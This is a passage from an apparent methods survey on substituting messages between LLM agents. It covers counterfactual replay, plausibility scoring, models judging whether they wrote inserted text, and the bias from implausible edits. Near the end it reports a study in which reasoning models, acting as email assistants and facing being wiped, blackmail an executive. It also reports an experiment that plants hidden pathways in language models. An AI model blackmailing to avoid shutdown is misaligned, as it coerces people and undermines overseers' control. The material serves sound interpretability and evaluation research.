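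Ravfogel and colleagues accept that data cannot settle the choice of noise in general. They defend Gumbel noise as simple and well established in research on how people choose. Experimenters who run their own sender can sample the original message with Gumbel noise and save that noise for the replay. The replay then shows what that program would have written, although another sampler with the same probabilities would have given a different message.

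Beckers argues that fresh draws under the changed prompt are valid counterfactuals. In his view, replay adds a preference for outputs close to the original, which helps with some purposes and hinders others. His argument is a good reason to use fresh draws in most experiments on a receiver. Fresh draws also require no access to token scores and no assumption about shared noise, and the receiver effect is already an average over the sender's messages. Replay is more useful when the experimenter wants a close counterpart to one specific report.

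### Replaying the meaning instead of the tokens

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. Token-level replay always makes the observed token more likely, even if that token means something else in the new context. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In a second scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Replay makes option 2 more likely again, even though the agent's first choice was cautious and this one would be reckless.

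Their method assigns each action to a category of meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and works in three steps. It first infers the noise behind the category of the observed action, then uses that noise to predict a category in the new context. Finally, it draws an action in the new context that fits the predicted category:

p(action | category, new context) ∝ p(category | action, new context) × p(action | new context)

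The last step is resampling with a filter. Suppose a tester's reports are classed as confident, hedged or negative, and changing the log changes the probabilities of these categories from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the original report was confident, then with Gumbel noise at the level of categories, the new report is confident with probability 0.50, hedged with 0.46 and negative with 0.04. The experimenter picks a category with these probabilities, then samples reports from the tester, given the altered log, until one belongs to that category. This takes about three draws on average for a confident report and ten for a negative one. The method needs only samples from the sender, so it also works with hosted models.

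The categories can come from an expert or from another language model that groups the actions automatically. Categories that are too broad hide differences that matter to the release agent, while overly narrow ones bring back some of the detail the method was meant to ignore. Classifier errors can also affect how the logged report is labelled and which replacement is chosen.

Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over all the original choices, match the ordinary distribution of actions in the new context. Every row of the table above also meets this condition, so the proof doesn't show that the categories are linked across contexts in the right way. In experiments on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, their method preserved meaning from the original to the counterfactual better than token-level replay did. These results support using the method when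 the experimenter wants to preserve meaning, but they can't establish what the sender would have written in that run.

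## Testing whether the sender could have written the message

A report needs this test if it was edited or if the tester received a different prompt, but not if it was resampled from the tester with the same context and settings as the original run.

### Scoring one message under the sender

The most direct test uses the sender's own probabilities. The experimenter gives the sender's model its full context c, followed by the substituted message, and reads off the probability that the model assigned to each token before seeing it. The model writes nothing new. With N tokens in the message, the score is the average log-probability per token:

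s(m) = (1/N) × log p(m | c)

Dividing by N keeps long messages from scoring badly just because they are long. The context has to include the tester's log and instructions, because without them the score measures whether the text is fluent, not whether this tester would send it here.

The experimenter then scores fresh reports drawn from the same context for comparison. Suppose 200 of them average −0.9, in natural logarithms, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An edited report that scores −1.6 is seven standard deviations below the average, so it is far too improbable. One that scores −0.4 is five standard deviations above the average, which is also atypical because fresh reports are rarely so predictable.

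An unusually high probability can be a sign that the sender would not have written a message. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely result of 100 flips is 100 heads, with an average log-probability of −0.51 per flip, but nearly every real series has about 60 heads and averages about −0.67. Similarly, an editor that picks the most likely word at every step will write a report that the tester, which samples its words, would almost never produce.

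The scores may not follow a bell curve, so ranks are safer. If the edited report scores below all 200 draws, a genuine draw would have a 1 in 201 chance of doing the same.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, describe a version that needs no fresh draws. The surprise of a token is −log p, and the entropy at a position is the surprise the model expects there on average. They prove that, in a long text sampled from a model, the average surprise l approaches the average entropy h. They also calculate a standard deviation for the gap,

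λ = (1/N) × √(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

where λₙ is the standard deviation of the surprise at position n. They suggest treating a text as foreign if l exceeds h + 3λ.

In their tests, text that Llama 3.1 8B generated stayed within 2λ of h. A magazine article and a text by ChatGPT o1 Pro were several deviations too surprising. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which the model had evidently memorised, were several deviations too predictable. Even if the model gave each token of such an excerpt a probability of 99%, it would probably depart from the wording within about 100 tokens.

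This shortcut is less reliable for messages between agents, and it has three problems that fresh draws avoid. First, the messages can be very short. Mudireddy and colleagues call 1,000 tokens relatively short, and the tester's report has only 16 words. Second, their error bound rests on an informal argument that treats the token choices as independent. Third, h depends on the text being tested. If an edit makes the text unfamiliar to the model, the model's predictions become less certain, h rises, and later odd words look less odd.

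### Finding the join

The token scores can also show where an edit begins and ends. The small edit from earlier replaced "all tests pass" with "some tests may fail" and left "ready to release" in place. The surprises below are invented but fit the probabilities given earlier for that edit, if each word is one token and line breaks are ignored.

| Words | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The ten words of test counts | 11.1 in total |
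| some | 7.0 |
| tests | 0.2 |
| may | 1.5 |
| fail | 0.5 |
| ready | 6.7 |
| to | 0.1 |
| release | 0.1 |

The total is 27.2 over 17 words, which gives the score of −1.6. Most of the excess comes from "Some", the first word of the new text, and "ready", the first unedited word after it.

The longer rewrite, which ended with "rerun before release", has a total surprise of 21.2 over 22 words, so its score is −0.96. That is well within the range of the fresh draws.

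In a long message, an average can hide a single very surprising word. In a 300-token report, a word with a surprise of 7.0 changes the score by only 0.02. The experimenter should therefore also record the largest surprise in each message and compare it with the largest in each fresh draw.

Some words are hard to predict in any report, such as a number that could take many values. Subtracting the entropy at each position from the word's surprisal corrects for this. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) found that this difference centres on roughly zero in text written by people, so a large positive value points to an odd word rather than an unpredictable position.

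The effect of a join can extend beyond one word. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, appended tokens of varying surprise to a fixed context and measured the entropy of the next prediction. If S is the surprise of the added token and H the entropy before it, the relative change in entropy was roughly

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

with a similar value of a in all three conditions they tested. A more surprising token therefore left the model less certain about what came next.

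They also found this kind of uncertainty when the words were the model's own but the context was wrong. They took an opening such as "Haggis is", which the model had written when asked to describe haggis, and placed it after a request to think of any food. In all eight topics, the rest of the answer had higher entropy than it did after the original request. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the figure caption and the abstract both say entropy was higher.) So scoring a message in its full context may reveal that it doesn't fit there, even when it sounds like the sender.

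### A normal score for an impossible message

Models usually output raw probabilities, before any top-p cut-off is applied. Suppose the tester's model gives "all" a probability of 0.97 at the start of the third line. With a cut-off of 0.95, the sampler keeps only "all". Neither edit could then occur, even though the longer rewrite has a normal score of −0.96.

The experimenter checks whether the sender could have written the message by applying the original temperature and cut-off at each position. If the sampler would exclude the message's token at any position, p(m | c) is zero and the score is minus infinity.

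The scoring code may hide the fact that the sampler could never produce a message. Mudireddy and colleagues generated text from the 100 most probable tokens at each step. When they scored outside text containing a token not on that list, they replaced the least probable entry with that token. This suits their purpose, but here it would give a finite score to an impossible message.

The fresh draws provide a check on the settings. All of them should pass the cut-off test, except in rare cases where small numerical differences push a borderline token outside the cut-off. If many fail, the experimenter has probably reconstructed the temperature, cut-off or context wrongly.

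### Senders that reason before they write

If the tester writes hidden reasoning r before the report, p(m | c) is the sum described earlier, taken over all possible reasoning. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sum from the probability of the same answer with no reasoning. Computing the report's probability directly after the prompt, with no reasoning in between, therefore gives the wrong quantity.

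Nobody can list every possible line of reasoning, so the experimenter estimates the sum. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) samples reasoning up to the marker that ends it, then scores the answer after each sample. With K samples,

p(m | c) ≈ (1/K) × [p(m | c, r₁) + … + p(m | c, r_K)]

Scoring a message takes many lines of reasoning, whereas writing it takes only one. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) makes this point about answers to questions.

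Suppose, as before, that the tester's reasoning raises a concern in 4% of runs, and that the last two lines of the longer rewrite have a probability of 1 in 1,000 after such reasoning and 1 in 10 million after any other. The correct average is about 1 in 25,000, and almost all of it comes from the runs that raise a concern. With 20 sampled runs, there is a 44% chance that none raises a concern, and the estimate is then about 400 times too low. With 100, that chance is under 2%.

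The experimenter has to average the probabilities, not their logarithms. In this example, averaging the logarithms gives about 1 in 7 million. The experimenter should also sample the reasoning with the original settings. Otherwise each sample needs a weight to correct for the difference. *HyPER* (2026) derives such weights and notes that the estimates become unstable for rare answers.

Each fresh draw should also be scored after the reasoning from the other draws. A report usually scores well after the reasoning that produced it, so scoring each draw after its own reasoning would make the edits look worse than they are. To find a join, the experimenter can average the probabilities at each position across the samples of reasoning, giving more weight to reasoning that made the preceding words likely.

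### A rare feature lowers the score

Only 2% of the tester's reports express doubt, so a typical doubtful report contains some unlikely choice. That choice lowers the report's total log-probability by about ln 50, or 3.9. In a report of 20 tokens, this lowers the average log-probability per token by about 0.2, from −0.9 to −1.1. A genuine doubtful report could therefore fall two standard deviations below the average of all sampled reports, and the token where the doubt begins may be especially improbable.

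The right comparison is with draws that also express doubt. *A kernel Stein test of goodness of fit for sequential models* (2022) applies the same principle to test whether GPT-2 generates questions in the expected way, comparing only texts that end in a question mark. About four of the tester's reports in 200 draws express doubt, which is too few to estimate a spread. A more reasonable minimum is roughly 2,000 draws, which yield 40 such reports, as calculated earlier.

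If the tester never expresses doubt in 2,000 draws, this comparison isn't possible. The experimenter can then say only that the true rate is probably below 0.15%.

### Testing a whole set of messages

Studies often replace hundreds of messages, one or a few in each context. An editing method can leave a small trace in every message without making any one of them improbable, but a test on the whole set can detect that trace.

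One option is to train a classifier to separate substituted messages from sampled ones, then measure its accuracy on messages it hasn't seen. If it can't beat 50%, it has found no difference. With 100 messages of each kind in the test set, chance gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so 57% is weak evidence of a difference and 80% is strong evidence. Both sets should have the target feature, here doubt, or the classifier will learn to recognise that instead. It should also see the tester's log with each report, so that it can detect claims that contradict the log as well as the wrong style.

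The words or features that the classifier relies on most can help the experimenter improve the edits. But if the classifier fails to separate the sets, that may only mean it is weak or had too few examples.

Kernel two-sample tests need no training. A kernel k is a measure of similarity between two texts, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within the sets with similarity between them. If x and x′ are substituted messages and y and y′ are sampled ones,

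MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

To find how large the difference between the two sets of messages would be by chance, the experimenter pools the messages, then repeatedly divides them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculates the difference. *The "code" of Ethics* (2023) uses this permutation test to check whether two sets of programs came from the same code generator.

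The kernel determines which differences the test can find. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which checks whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, compares texts position by position. It finds that this works well for common changes such as compressing or retraining the model. But one inserted word shifts everything after it, as with CausalFlow's minimality score. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a simpler kernel for agents' tool choices, which is 1 if two choices in the same situation match and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences in each choice's frequency.

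This simpler kernel can also compare reports by type. Of the tester's doubtful reports, 80% recommend rerunning the tests and 20% don't. If none of the edited reports recommends a rerun, MMD² is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28, out of a maximum of 2. The test would easily detect this difference, but it would miss a change of tone that doesn't affect whether a report recommends a rerun.

When every message has its own context, ranks are often easier to interpret than MMD. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues, which compares one output from a provider with about 100 from a trusted copy of the model for each prompt. An experimenter can adapt it by ranking each edited report's score among the scores of fresh draws from the same log. If the edits are on-distribution, the ranks are evenly spread. Ranks that cluster at the low end mean the edits are too improbable,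 and ranks that cluster at the high end mean they are too predictable.

The results of all these tests depend on sample size. A set of 20 edited messages may pass because the test has little power, while a set of 20,000 may fail because of a trivial difference in punctuation. The experimenter should therefore consider the size of the difference as well as its statistical significance. The latent-channel audit described earlier mentions a realism check but doesn't report the size of the difference.

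### When the provider returns no probabilities

Many hosted models return text but no token scores. The classifier and MMD tests still work because they need only samples, but both sets of samples have to come from the same service at about the same time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the MMD between two instances of the same model can be quite large, even with a reputable provider.

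An open-weight model can serve as a substitute scorer. The experimenter gives it the tester's context and has it score both the edits and messages sampled from the tester. The absolute scores provide little evidence about the tester, but a clear gap between the two sets shows that the edits differ from what the tester writes. If there is no gap, the substitute may just be insensitive to the tester's habits.

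Neither method gives the probability of one particular report, but counting can show how common that type of report is. If none of 200 sampled reports both expresses doubt and recommends release, that combination probably occurs in fewer than 1.5% of reports.

### Asking the sender whether it wrote the text

The experimenter could also place the report in the tester's own turn and ask the tester whether it wrote the report. The best evidence on this comes from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, whose test of 14 models in fixed conversations was described earlier. Its main experiment examined eight models more closely.

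The researchers used 1,527 harmless either-or questions generated by GPT-5, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept those a model answered the same way every time, leaving 346 to 673 per model. They then inserted text for or against the model's preference in one of three places: its reasoning, the opening words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. For the main results, the same model had written this text on request, as a tester might edit its own report.

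Afterwards, the model had to say whether any of its earlier text came from someone else, answering "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. Balanced accuracy averages the share of inserted text the model labels "not me" and the share of its own text it labels "me", so guessing gives 50%.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy between 55% and 68%, depending on where the text was. When the text opposed its preference, it disowned 34% of insertions in its reasoning, 35% in the opening of its answer, and 9% of complete earlier turns. It never disowned its own text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned more of the insertions, 89% in its reasoning and 66% in openings. It also wrongly disowned 2.6% of its own openings, so its balanced accuracy for openings was about 82%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were also above chance. The other four models disowned almost nothing, so their balanced accuracies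 were close to 50%.

Style had a large effect on the Claude models. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also tried absurd styles, with these detection rates:

| Model | Pirate dialect | Capitals and exclamation marks | Cute internet speech ("uwu") |
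|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 19.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 55.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4% | 3.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-coder | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

DeepSeek V3 accepted every pirate passage as its own. An experimenter who relied on its answer would conclude that it could have written anything.

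The wording of the question also affects accuracy. For text that opposed Opus 4.5's preference and was inserted into its reasoning, accuracy was 72% with the standard question, 86% when the question explained how insertion works and what to look for, and 96% when the model could reason first. Elsewhere, the paper gives the standard figure as 67.6%. Accuracy was lower in every condition when the question did not mention tampering.

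The researchers then used four wordings on longer transcripts, including runs in which agents fixed software bugs. The table shows balanced accuracy on these software tasks, which are the closest to the tester's work.

| Model | No mention of insertion | Plain question | Told what to look for | Invited to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 54.3% | 86.3% | 78.0% |
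| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 56.9% | 46.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.2% | 41.0% | 58.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.2% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 48.8% |

No wording was best for every model. Reasoning had helped Opus 4.5 with the preference questions, but on this task it lowered the model's performance to close to chance. The ranking of models could also reverse depending on the type of transcript. On ordinary chats, GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% with the plain question and Opus 4.5 scored 52.3%.

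Models gave some correct answers for reasons that had little to do with who wrote the text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful software runs as their own than failed ones. The testing software had also added hidden tags to messages by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. The tags raised Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chats from 10% to 34%. Before asking a model to judge authorship, an experimenter should check the raw request for text the software added.

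### Whether asking is a usable test

"Not me" can be a useful answer if the model rarely disowns its own text, but "me" is almost no evidence that the sender could have written the message. Suppose half of an experimenter's edits are implausible and the sender detects 9% of those, as Opus 4.5 did with complete earlier turns. If the sender answers "me", the chance that the edit is implausible falls only from 50% to 48%.

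Good imitation makes the answer even less informative. When the writing model had five genuine answers to copy, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Yet the text still argued against a preference that Opus 4.5 had expressed seven times out of seven, so there is little reason to think that it would have written the text unprompted.

The model's answer about authorship isn't a readout of its probabilities either. G. and Lindsey studied how Llama-3.1-70B reports that someone else wrote the start of its answer. They could reverse its verdict by replacing its stored representation of the user's question after it had finished answering. The part of this change along the model's internal measures of surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, and the rest had the full effect. They tested only one model on a few simple topics, but the result suggests that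 asking a model whether it wrote a text can give a different result from scoring the text by the model's probabilities.

Letting the sender continue an edited message may be more informative than asking about it. In the preference experiment, Opus 4.5 returned to its own view in 48.6% of cases after text opposing that view was inserted into its reasoning, often without saying that anything was wrong. How often the eight models did this depended strongly on whether the text opposed their preference, while changing the style had little effect. An experimenter could therefore give the tester the first half of a report edited to express doubt and see whether it backs away from the doubt. The right control is the first halves of genuine reports that express doubt. However, only 23 of the 75 combinations of model and provider that the researchers tried continued a partial answer properly.

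### A decision procedure

The experimenter should choose the thresholds before the receiver reads any substituted message, so that the results can't influence which messages pass.

1. Decide whether the comparison needs an on-distribution message. If it concerns the response to one specified text, whoever might write it, skip the remaining steps.
2. Read the message against the sender's log. Reject it if it reports something the log doesn't contain or contradicts itself.
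3. Draw from the sender in the original context until at least 40 messages have the target feature. If that isn't feasible, treat the message as unsupported by the sender's behaviour, even if it reads well.
4. Set some of these draws aside and put them through every later test. If they fail, correct the context, the settings or the test before judging any edit.
5. If token probabilities are available, apply the original temperature and cut-off. Reject any message with a token that the sampler excludes. For a sender with hidden reasoning, reject it only if this happens after every sampled line of reasoning, and treat that verdict as provisional.
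6. Score the message, averaging over reasoning where necessary, and rank it among the draws with the target feature. Reject it if it falls in the most extreme 2.5% at either end, which takes more than 40 draws to establish. With fewer, reject it only if it lies clearly outside their range.
7. Compare its largest surprise with theirs. If it has a larger spike, revise the text at that point and repeat the tests.
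8. For a set of messages, check that the ranks are evenly spread, and run a classifier or MMD test against draws with the same feature. Without token probabilities, this step replaces steps 5 to 7.
9. Ask the sender only as an extra screen, with genuine messages mixed in and more than one wording. Investigate any "not me", and give no credit for "me".
10. If a message fails, use one of the draws from step 3 in its place. If the experiment needs that exact wording, keep it and describe the result as the response to a specified text.

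## How implausible messages distort conclusions about the receiver

A substituted message that fails the plausibility tests can still lead to the right conclusion about the receiver, because the receiver may respond to it as it does to the sender's real messages. The possible error depends on the difference between two averages.

### The bias from a substituted message

Write p₁(m) for the distribution of the sender's own messages with the target feature. In the running example, p₁(m) = p(m | c, doubt). Write q(m) for the distribution of the substituted messages, whatever method produced them. If the experimenter uses one typed sentence in every run, q gives that sentence a probability of 1. As before, g(m) is the probability that the receiver takes the action of interest after reading m. The bias is the receiver's average response to the substituted messages minus its average response to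 the sender's own:

B = Σ q(m) g(m) − Σ p₁(m) g(m)

The release agent ships 90% of the time after clean reports, 30% of the time after doubtful reports drawn from the tester, and 55% of the time after the typed sentence "All tests pass, but I am not certain". The typed sentence therefore introduces a bias of +25 points, so doubt seems to lower the release rate by 35 points instead of 60.

The bias also depends on the receiver. Suppose the team moves the release agent to another model. The new release agent still ships 90% of the time after clean reports, but it ships 50% of the time after sampled doubts and 80% after a handwritten doubt. If the team used only the handwritten doubt, it would measure a drop of 10 points instead of 40, and might conclude that the new agent mostly ignores doubt.

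More runs of the same text make this worse, in a sense, because they make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. After 1,000 runs with the handwritten doubt, the 95% confidence interval is about 77.5% to 82.5%.

### A bound on the bias

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

TV(q, p₁) = ½ Σ |q(m) − p₁(m)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no message in common. To see how it limits the bias, rewrite the bias as

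B = Σ [q(m) − p₁(m)] g(m)

Both distributions sum to 1, so the positive differences in brackets add up to TV and the negative ones to −TV. Since g lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if g is 1 wherever the difference is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Therefore

|B| ≤ TV(q, p₁)

Suppose an editing method produces the tester's own doubtful reports, at their usual relative frequencies, 90% of the time, and messages the tester would never write the other 10%. The distance is then 0.1, so the bias can't exceed 10 points, however the release agent reacts to the bad edits.

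For one handwritten text T that the tester never produces, q(T) is 1 and p₁(T) is 0. The distance is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, so the bound allows a bias of up to 100 points, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. Measuring g(T) helps only a little. If g(T) is 0.80, the average for the tester's own doubts could still be anything from 0 to 1, so the bias lies somewhere between −20 and +80 points.

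A single report drawn from the tester is also at a distance of almost 1 from p₁, because any one report has a tiny probability. But drawing reports at random gives an unbiased estimate, and its error shrinks with more draws. With 40 independent draws, each read once by the release agent, the standard error is at most 0.5/√40, or about 8 percentage points.

The classifier test described earlier gives a lower limit on TV. With equal numbers of substituted and sampled messages, the best possible classifier is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so an accuracy of 80% shows that TV is at least 0.6. The bound on the bias requires an upper limit on TV, which the test does not give.

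### Harmless differences and wrong mechanisms

A large distance doesn't have to produce a large bias. If every edited report ends with an extra blank line, a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, but the release agent may behave exactly as it would without the line.

Grant and colleagues make the same distinction for activation patching. They found that three common ways of intervening on a network's internal state all pushed it away from the states that occur naturally. They call such a shift v harmless if it doesn't change the output of the rest of the network, ψ, so that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every state x of interest. They call it pernicious if it activates pathways that the network doesn't use on natural inputs, or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether a shift does harm depends on the claim being tested. The handwritten doubt may be enough to show that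 a release agent can respond to doubt, but not how strongly it responds to the tester's doubt.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) note a related problem with feature attribution. In one common form, researchers delete or alter parts of an input to find out which parts a prediction depends on. If the prediction changes, the missing words may have carried information, or the model may have handled the damaged input badly.

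Liu and Chen showed experimentally that an intervention can even produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate the pathways. Liu and Chen could also disable the pathways, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

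On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", they tried to find the interventions that worked through a planted pathway by measuring how far each altered state lay from natural ones. Two standard distance measures did worse than chance, averaging 0.21 to 0.46 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Those interventions were, if anything, closer to the natural states than the others were.

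Even when the bias is zero, the explanation for the receiver's behavior can be wrong. Suppose the new release agent ships 50% of the time after a handwritten doubt, the same as after sampled doubts, but only because it takes the odd formatting as a sign that the tester has crashed. We would measure the right rate but wrongly attribute it to the doubt, and the effect might disappear once someone tidied the formatting. A small edit distance wouldn't rule this out.

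The risk is greater when the experimenter searches for an intervention that works. Liu and Chen trained a search method on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway. Of the interventions it found that worked, 81% to 100% relied mainly on those pathways. This is another reason not to choose edits by whether they change the receiver's decision.

It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified networks. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of it. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the search couldn't use the direction that normally carries the answer.

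### Errors in the other direction

In the running example, the handwritten doubt makes the effect look too small, perhaps because the release agent gives little weight to a remark that contradicts the test counts. An implausible message can also make the effect look too large. If the release agent treats the message as a sign that someone has tampered with the tester, it may ship only 15% of the time. The bias is then −35 points, and the measured drop is 75 points instead of 40.

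The sign of the measured effect can change too. A contradictory report might prompt the release agent to run the tests itself. If the tests all pass, the agent may ship every time, which would make doubt appear to raise the release rate by 10 points.

There is good evidence that out-of-place text can derail a model, though it comes from tests on models' own reasoning, not on messages. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions they could already solve. They stopped each model partway through its reasoning, inserted the first fifth of the reasoning it had written for a different question, and let it continue. On mathematics questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. On coding questions the figure was 59.1%.

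Recovery rates varied widely between models. On the mathematics questions, Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time, while AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best mathematics scores without interruptions, recovered only 33.4%. A receiver's general ability is therefore a poor predictor of how much an odd text will disrupt it.

In a separate test, Li and Goyal gave ten of the models the opening of a stronger model's correct reasoning on mathematics problems they almost never solved alone. None solved more than 9.2% of the problems common to all ten. So these models made little use of a helpful passage, even though an irrelevant one could mislead them. Neither test measures B, because neither has a matching passage that the model would have written at that point. The inserted passages were also much longer than a sentence of doubt. But the tests do show that an experimenter can't treat the effect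 of an implausible message as a cautious estimate of the real effect.

### Correcting the bias by reweighting

If the substituted messages overlap with the sender's own, the experimenter can correct the average with the same kind of weight as for a prompted sender:

w(m) = p₁(m) / q(m)

Messages that the editor writes too often then count for less, and messages it writes too rarely count for more. In the weighted average, q(m) cancels out:

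Σ q(m) × [p₁(m) / q(m)] × g(m) = Σ p₁(m) g(m)

Suppose, as before, that 80% of the tester's doubtful reports also recommend rerunning the tests. An editing model asked to add doubt recommends a rerun in only 10% of its edits.

| Type of doubtful report | Share of the tester's reports | Share of the edits | Weight | New release agent ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a recommendation to rerun | 80% | 10% | 8 | 42% |
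| Without one | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 82% |

The tester's mix gives a release rate of 50%, and the editor's mix gives 78%. Weighting the edits brings the rate back to 50%:

0.10 × 8 × 0.42 + 0.90 × 0.22 × 0.82 = 0.50

The correction greatly reduces precision. In a set of 100 edits, the ten that recommend a rerun carry 80% of the weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 15.5, so the 100 edits provide about as much precision as 16 reports drawn from the tester.

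Now suppose the editor never recommends a rerun. No weighting can recover the effect of reports that do, because there are no edits of that type to count more heavily. The edits all get the same weight, and if the experimenter rescales the weights to average 1, as is common, the estimate is 82%. The problem is visible before rescaling, when the weights average 0.2 instead of about 1 because the edits cover only a fifth of the tester's doubtful reports. Without an assumption about the missing reports, the true release rate could be anywhere from 16% to 96%.

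If a person writes a text that the tester never produces, its weight is zero and no data remain. There is also usually no way to calculate q for text that a person made up.

Weighting by type also assumes that the release agent responds to an edited report as it would to a genuine report of the same type. It corrects how often each type appears, but not any reaction to the editor's wording. Weighting each exact text avoids that assumption, but the weights are as unstable as those for a prompted sender. If the editor's and the tester's probabilities differ by a factor of 1.5 at each of 20 tokens, a single weight can reach about 3,300.

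### Inserting sentences into a model's reasoning

Macar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how plausibility changes measured effects. They studied four reasoning models, namely a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek R1. In the main scenario, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. For each model, they generated 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail. They also ran a whistleblowing scenario.

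They then inserted sentences that might deter the model. Each sentence raised an alternative, a consequence, a doubt or an ethical concern, suggested a pause, or questioned the current approach. In each line of reasoning, they chose the five positions where resampling had shown that the existing sentence mattered most. The inserted sentences came from four sources:

- handwritten sentences, which the researchers composed to discourage blackmail;
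- cross-model sentences, from another model's reasoning;
- same-model sentences, which the model had written in a different context;
- resampled sentences, which the model produced at that exact position.

The resampled sentences, which they filtered by embedding similarity as described earlier, are the only on-distribution sentences of the four.

Most of the off-distribution sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some meanings they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar when Macar and colleagues chose the positions at random.

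They also classified the model's response to each insertion, using the 128 characters on either side. The model could ignore the inserted sentence (no effect), refer to it but keep its plan (acknowledgment), or change its approach (plan shift). An appendix reports the same test on problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan shift |
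|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Cross-model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same-model | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but resampled sentences produced only slightly more plan shifts. Most of the difference was in acknowledgments, which were 21.1% for resampled sentences and about 10% for the rest. The paper gives no error bars for the blackmail and whistleblowing figures, so the 2.7-point gap in plan shifts between resampled and handwritten sentences may be due to chance.

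Plan shifts are also an imperfect guide to the final decision. In one example, the model was thinking about the executive's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then switched to a plan to exploit the affair. This counts as a plan shift, even though it moves the model closer to blackmail.

In a presentation of the study, Macar and colleagues attributed the weak effects to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites an inserted sentence because it seems "not me" or "not relevant". These two reasons correspond to the out-of-character and out-of-place messages described earlier.

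The same-model sentences help separate the two explanations because they match the model's style but don't fit the context. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored them about as often as it ignored another model's sentences. The two kinds sometimes had identical wording, and the paper gives "But I'm not sure" as an example of both. The similar rates suggest that fitting the context mattered more than matching the style, though same-model sentences did somewhat better than cross-model ones in the whistleblowing scenario.

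Macar and colleagues also had an agent with access to the model's token probabilities construct sentences, but these still had less effect than resampled sentences. They conclude that matching the distribution matters more than the raw probability of the tokens. This agrees with the earlier point that a very probable text can be atypical.

The mathematics results show that implausible text doesn't weaken every measure in every task. The resampled sentences had no local effect more often than the others, at 32.3%, and the handwritten ones least often, at 9.2%. Yet the resampled sentences also had the highest average effect, at 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. They seem to have had either no effect or a large one. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context, which is plausible because a reminder to check a calculation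 makes sense almost anywhere.

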